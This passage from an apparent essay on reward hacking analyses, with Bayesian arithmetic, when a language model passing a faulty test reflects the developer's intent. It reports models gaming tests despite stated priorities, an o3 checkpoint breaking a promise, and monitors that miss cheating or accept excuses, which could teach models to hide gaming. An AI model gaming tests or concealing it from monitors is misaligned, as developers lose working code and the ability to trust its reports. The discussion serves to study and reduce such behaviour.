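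For example, suppose a designer tells the boat to go for the targets. If she is thinking only of the training course, where the targets are on the way to the finish, she might say this half the time whether she wants wins or points. If she is thinking of all future courses, she would say it 90 percent of the time if she wants points and 5 percent if she wants wins. If both goals are equally likely beforehand, and so are both ranges of courses, her instruction makes it 72 percent likely that she wants points. But if the boat has learned from another source that she wants wins, the instruction makes it 91 percent likely that she was thinking only of the training course. The boat should then ignore the instruction when it is in the lagoon.

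A written instruction, like a reward designed for a training environment, is reliable only for the situations its author had in mind. Language has the advantage that the author can specify those situations or state which of two requirements takes priority. However, designers usually adjust a reward by trial and error, whereas a user may write an instruction once and never test it.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, describe a prompt as a "lossy projection" of what the user wants. In their account, the user's unspoken intention is the true reward, the prompt is the proxy, and anything the user silently assumed or rejected is open to exploitation. For example, a user who asks for fast code may get code that nobody can maintain. Belenky et al. suggest working backwards from each case of gaming to what the user left unsaid.

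The analogy works well for omissions, but it has two limits. First, what a prompt conveys depends on its reader, whereas a fixed rule yields the same number for everyone. A reader who knows how programmers work can infer much of what the prompt omits. Second, omission cannot explain the METR and ImpossibleBench results, because the prompts stated the relevant wish and the models often ignored it.

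Developers can also turn the words themselves into a reward. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), users described the behaviour they wanted or gave a few examples of it, and a language model such as GPT-3 produced the reward by judging a learning agent's behaviour against that text. On three tasks, the agents matched users' objectives better than agents whose reward function came from supervised learning. Because the reward depends on how the language model interprets the text, an agent could still earn a high reward without doing what the user wanted.

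### When the instruction and the test disagree

One altered ImpossibleBench task asks for a function that counts certain numbers within a range. For one range, the description implies an answer of 2, but the test expects 3. Nobody trains on these results, but in training, a model would be rewarded for passing the test.

Let *t* be the probability that the description correctly states what the developer wants in this case, and *u* the same probability for the test. If only 2 and 3 are possible, both are equally likely beforehand, and errors in the description and the test are independent, then

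odds that the developer wants 2 = *t*/(1 − *t*) × (1 − *u*)/*u*.

| Trust in the description | Trust in the test | Probability that the developer wants 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

A model that gives tests more weight than descriptions could therefore pass the faulty test in good faith. This policy has some justification, since in many software projects people maintain the tests more carefully than the documentation.

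An instruction about priorities changes the result. Suppose 30 percent of developers who want the description followed would add that correct code matters more than passing flawed tests, while 1 percent of those who want the test's answer would. The instruction is then 30-to-1 evidence for the description, which raises the probability that the developer wants 2 from 0.17 to 0.86 even in the last row. ImpossibleBench's instructions included priorities of this kind, so good faith is a poor excuse for most of the cheating there.

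In the conflicting version, one test requires 2 and another requires 3. If both tests are equally reliable, they cancel out as evidence, and the description settles what the designer intended. A model that weighed the evidence would therefore cheat less often on conflicting tests than on one-off tests, as GPT-5 did on SWE-bench. But contradictory tests are also harder to pass by any trick, so a model that tried only to pass would also cheat less often on them.

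### Knowing and acting

A posterior affects behaviour only if the system cares about the intention. Suppose a model gives a weight of *s* to passing the test and 1 − *s* to doing what the developer wants, and assigns a probability of *p* to the developer wanting the description followed. Gaming the test is worth *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*), because the developer might want the test's answer after all. Following the description is worth (1 − *s*)*p*. The model games the test if

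*s* > (1 − *s*)(2*p* − 1).

When the model's confidence about the developer's intention is *p* = 0.83, it games the test if *s*, the weight it gives to passing, is above about 0.40. At *p* = 1, the threshold is 0.50. Making the model certain of the intention therefore changes its behaviour only if *s* is between about 0.40 and 0.50. A model that gives more than half the weight to passing will game the test even if it is certain what the developer intended.

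Better inference about intentions could have helped the boat in the lagoon, which had no concept of a race, and it can help a language model that misses an unstated requirement or relies on the wrong document. It might also help with some tasks where o3 answered that its gaming was intended, if those answers were sincere. It would do little for the late o3 checkpoint, which broke its promise while recalling that the leadership forbade doing so. It could even be harmful in such a model, because it would also help the model predict what the grader will accept.

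In those cases, developers need to change what training rewards or the choices available to the model. Giving GPT-5 the option to report a fault cut its cheating by 45 percentage points without teaching it anything new about the developer's wishes. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also made models worse at the original tasks.

Developers could also put a model's knowledge of the intention into the reward by having one model look for cheating and penalising whatever it finds. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Claude models used as monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench, but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench, where they accepted excuses such as backward compatibility. Training against such a monitor would penalise obvious cheating but still reward the kinds it misses. METR warns that this could teach models to hide their gaming,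 and suggests using the monitor to find exploits, then fixing the scoring program instead of penalising the model.
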